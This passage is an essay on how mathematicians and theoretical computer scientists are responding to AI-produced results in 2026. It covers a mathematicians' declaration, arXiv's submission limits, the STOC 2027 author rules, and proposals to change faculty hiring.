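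- The community keeps its expert understanding alive and chooses its own research directions.

The group sees a threat to each of them. For example, models write plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and they often fail to cite the work they draw on. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone else can evaluate them, and researchers may start choosing problems because AI can solve them.

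The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, track down the sources behind an AI result, and never credit an AI system as an author. It also asks them to consider avoiding some tools, even if that delays a result. The group wants mathematical societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to support laboratories that are independent of industry. It asks governments to strengthen authors' legal rights, regulate AI companies and pay for public computing.

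The group acknowledges that mathematicians have no formal say in what companies do. It asks that collaborations with industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy.

More than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. By June 19 it had 2,616 signatures. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the Fields medalist Peter Scholze signed it, according to The Next Web's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

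### A starting point

Understanding AI fairly called the declaration "more of a starting point than a complete vision" of mathematics in a very different world. Michael Harris, one of its 16 authors, wrote on Silicon Reckoner that their relations to AI were "extremely varied" and that they discussed the scope at length. This helps explain why the declaration is incomplete, since such a group can agree much more easily that authors should disclose their tools than on what mathematicians should do if AI becomes better at proving theorems.

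The advice to policymakers under the heading "Don't believe the hype" has held up least well. Anyone who assumed in June that companies were overstating their models' mathematical ability would have been badly wrong by November, although companies have a reason to exaggerate. The accompanying advice to consult mathematicians still makes sense.

The declaration asks mathematicians to practice open science, but it opposes letting companies train models on mathematicians' work without consent. An author can consistently want both, but it is hard to stop a company from using text that anyone can download.

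In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, points out that anyone can check a company's formal proof by computer without the company's permission. But automatic checking also makes formal proofs valuable for training, because a company can score a model's attempts without paying people to read them. Collas wants mathematicians to ask on what terms companies use their libraries of formal proofs, but doesn't treat the proofs' training value as a reason to stop formalizing.

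### How OpenAI and Anthropic release results

In line with the declaration, OpenAI declined to claim human authorship of its ten August results. Collas approved but noticed that the manuscripts named nobody, though people had helped prepare them. Readers could follow the account of the model's reasoning, but they had no one to invite to a seminar or to ask why the model had taken a particular direction.

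The declaration gives both credit and responsibility to people, which works when the people who sign a paper also found the proof. If a model found it, naming a human author exaggerates that person's contribution, but naming nobody leaves no one to answer for mistakes. A company could avoid both problems by naming someone as responsible for the paper without crediting that person with the proof.

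Collas suggests four questions for any company that announces a theorem. Is the complete argument public? Who chose the problem and its wording, and when? Who has checked the result independently? Is there a named person whom other mathematicians can question?

The October release improved on the August one by reporting how many problems OpenAI had tried, but it was worse in having Lean proofs for fewer than half of the results. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wrote that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can find approximate solutions, and got one. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

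Anthropic's results also came out in different forms: the Jacobian counterexample in a casual post, the work on zeta zeros in a full paper, and the work on the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with no paper.

Under the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, mathematicians should not announce a theorem unless they can provide full details in good time. Alpöge's 17 million lines literally met that standard, since every detail was public, but they didn't give readers an argument they could follow, which is largely why readers want the details.

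OpenAI is also offering 100,000 scientists free access to its models. Collas warns that this creates dependence, because the company can withdraw access at any time.

### arXiv limits submissions

Mathematicians usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal reviews them. Volunteers check that submissions are suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the archive received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

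On October 1, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris explained that moderators used to have to restrain only a few people, because most could not write papers fast enough to need a limit. The new limit is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. Rejected papers also count toward the limit. Avasthi argues that work done quickly with AI is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. This is a good argument against a permanent limit but a weaker one against a temporary limit, since arXiv can't find thousands of extra volunteer hours in a month.

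The archive received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, and the daily average barely changed, from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month is too short a period to show whether the limit helped. Few mathematicians write more than two papers a month, so the limit can't do much if the growth comes from more people submitting one paper each.

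These figures cover every subject on arXiv. A theoretical computer science conference gives a better idea of what happened in a field close to Knuth's.

### The rules for STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences, and an accepted paper can greatly help a young researcher's career. Its 99-member program committee voted to adopt several experimental rules for 2027.

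STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reason. AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, or why anyone cares about it. The committee feared that it would get too many submissions to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers at the conference would be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Its main rules are:

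- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human and give their names.
- The submitted papers are public.
- At least one author must explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers can use language models, but they should disclose how.

Making the papers public discourages people from sending in unfinished drafts. It also lets reviewers put a paper into a language model without breaking confidentiality.

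STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two similar conferences had just risen by 50 and 66 percent, so the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, more than twice the previous number. That is about 17 papers per committee member, even if only one member read each paper.

The increase doesn't show that the new rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived under the old ones. The five-paper limit probably affected few authors. It is based on the assumption that reviewers' attention is scarce and papers no longer are, so saving that attention is worth losing somebody's sixth paper.

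Giving up anonymity has a bigger downside, because anonymous review helps unknown authors by keeping reviewers from favoring famous names. The committee replied that authors should stand behind their work, that names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and that the other rules would be hard to apply to anonymous submissions.

STOC's rules also conflicted with arXiv's. Its call for papers told authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the November 2 deadline, but arXiv allowed each person only two submissions a month. Someone who finished five papers in October could have submitted at most four in time, two in October and two in the first two days of November. In the end the organizers posted the papers themselves.

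### Testing whether authors understand

The videos run for 20 to 30 minutes, and only the committee and reviewers can see them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear on screen and give the talk, but allow AI to help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch, but those who do may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the mathematics.

That is a harsh rule, especially since the committee also says it is mainly judging the paper. An author with an excellent theorem and a bad talk could lose out. The committee defends the rule by saying that STOC is a place to meet as well as a way to select papers, and a talk nobody can follow is of little use to the audience.

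An author could also memorize a script written by a model, and viewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions. But anyone who can explain a proof's main ideas and difficulties to experts for 20 minutes has probably learned a good deal about it. The video should reveal authors who have barely read their own papers, though it is less likely to reveal those who have studied a model's proof but can't take it further.

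The disclosure rule is harder to defend. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, understood that using AI would not count against a paper, so authors have no reason to lie. But then it is unclear what anyone should do with the information, since referees should look for errors and missing citations in every paper, whether or not the authors used AI.

One reason to disclose AI use is that referees never have time to check everything. If they know that a model wrote the proof, they can spend more time on the parts that models often get wrong. Disclosure would also help the committee judge its own experiment. Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, according to the declaration, and the American Mathematical Society has published related material.

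### Judging job candidates on three papers

Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word their disclosure statements carefully, or even misleadingly, if hiring committees use them. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so committees already had trouble finding out who did what. They could ask for recommendation letters, but Fortnow notes that AI now seems to write many of those too.

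A group of theory faculty proposed two changes to hiring. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example with a blackboard talk or longer mathematical interviews. In an interview, the committee can ask what happens if one assumption changes, which it can't do with a STOC video.

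In October, Huiberts wrote in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already judge people on only a few papers. The main research funders in Germany and the Netherlands consider only the few publications an applicant attaches, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

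Huiberts argues that counting only a researcher's best three papers removes the reason to rush out weak AI papers. A new paper then helps only if it is better than the current third best. A weekend project with ChatGPT won't be, and neither will a hasty paper written mainly to claim a result before someone else does.

The argument depends on committees reading the three papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone always read it. The limit also doesn't stop candidates from using AI on those three papers. Fortnow asks whether departments would then be rewarding skillful prompting and access to expensive models. Testing candidates' understanding helps with the prompting problem but not with unequal access, since someone with a better model can find a better theorem and then learn the proof.

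Under the July 2026 cutoff, older papers count as better evidence of what their authors can do. That is reasonable, but it favors people who already had many papers by then. A student who started research in 2025 may have only the three to show, while a slightly older rival can add a long list. The difference will shrink as new students replace those who began before the cutoff, but it will still affect students looking for jobs in the next few years.

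Fortnow also considers letting AI read applications and interview candidates about their research. AI would read the papers more thoroughly than busy professors do, especially those of candidates from less familiar universities. He suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.

### Where the new jobs are

The Leiden group warned that universities and funders might reward the use of AI for its own sake. Some of the year's hiring already suggests this. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Harvard's science departments began at least five such searches during a hiring freeze. In March, the dean of science had told department chairs that AI-related searches were their only chance to get new positions in the next year. Departments that needed new faculty therefore had a strong reason to ask for someone who uses AI,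 whatever their research priorities were.

Outside funders are also supporting AI-enabled research. The Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes a program of more than 120 early-career posts in such research across the sciences. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funds projects that use AI to speed up progress in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) advises candidates in theoretical computer science to discuss AI in their research and teaching statements, because departments need people to teach their new AI degrees.

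This doesn't conflict with the faculty proposal, because a department can hire someone who works with AI and still test how well that person understands mathematics. But Collas argues that understanding is now the scarce part of mathematics and that nobody pays for it directly. Reading a proof, explaining it and teaching it to students can take years, and a hiring committee that counts theorems will give little credit for that work.
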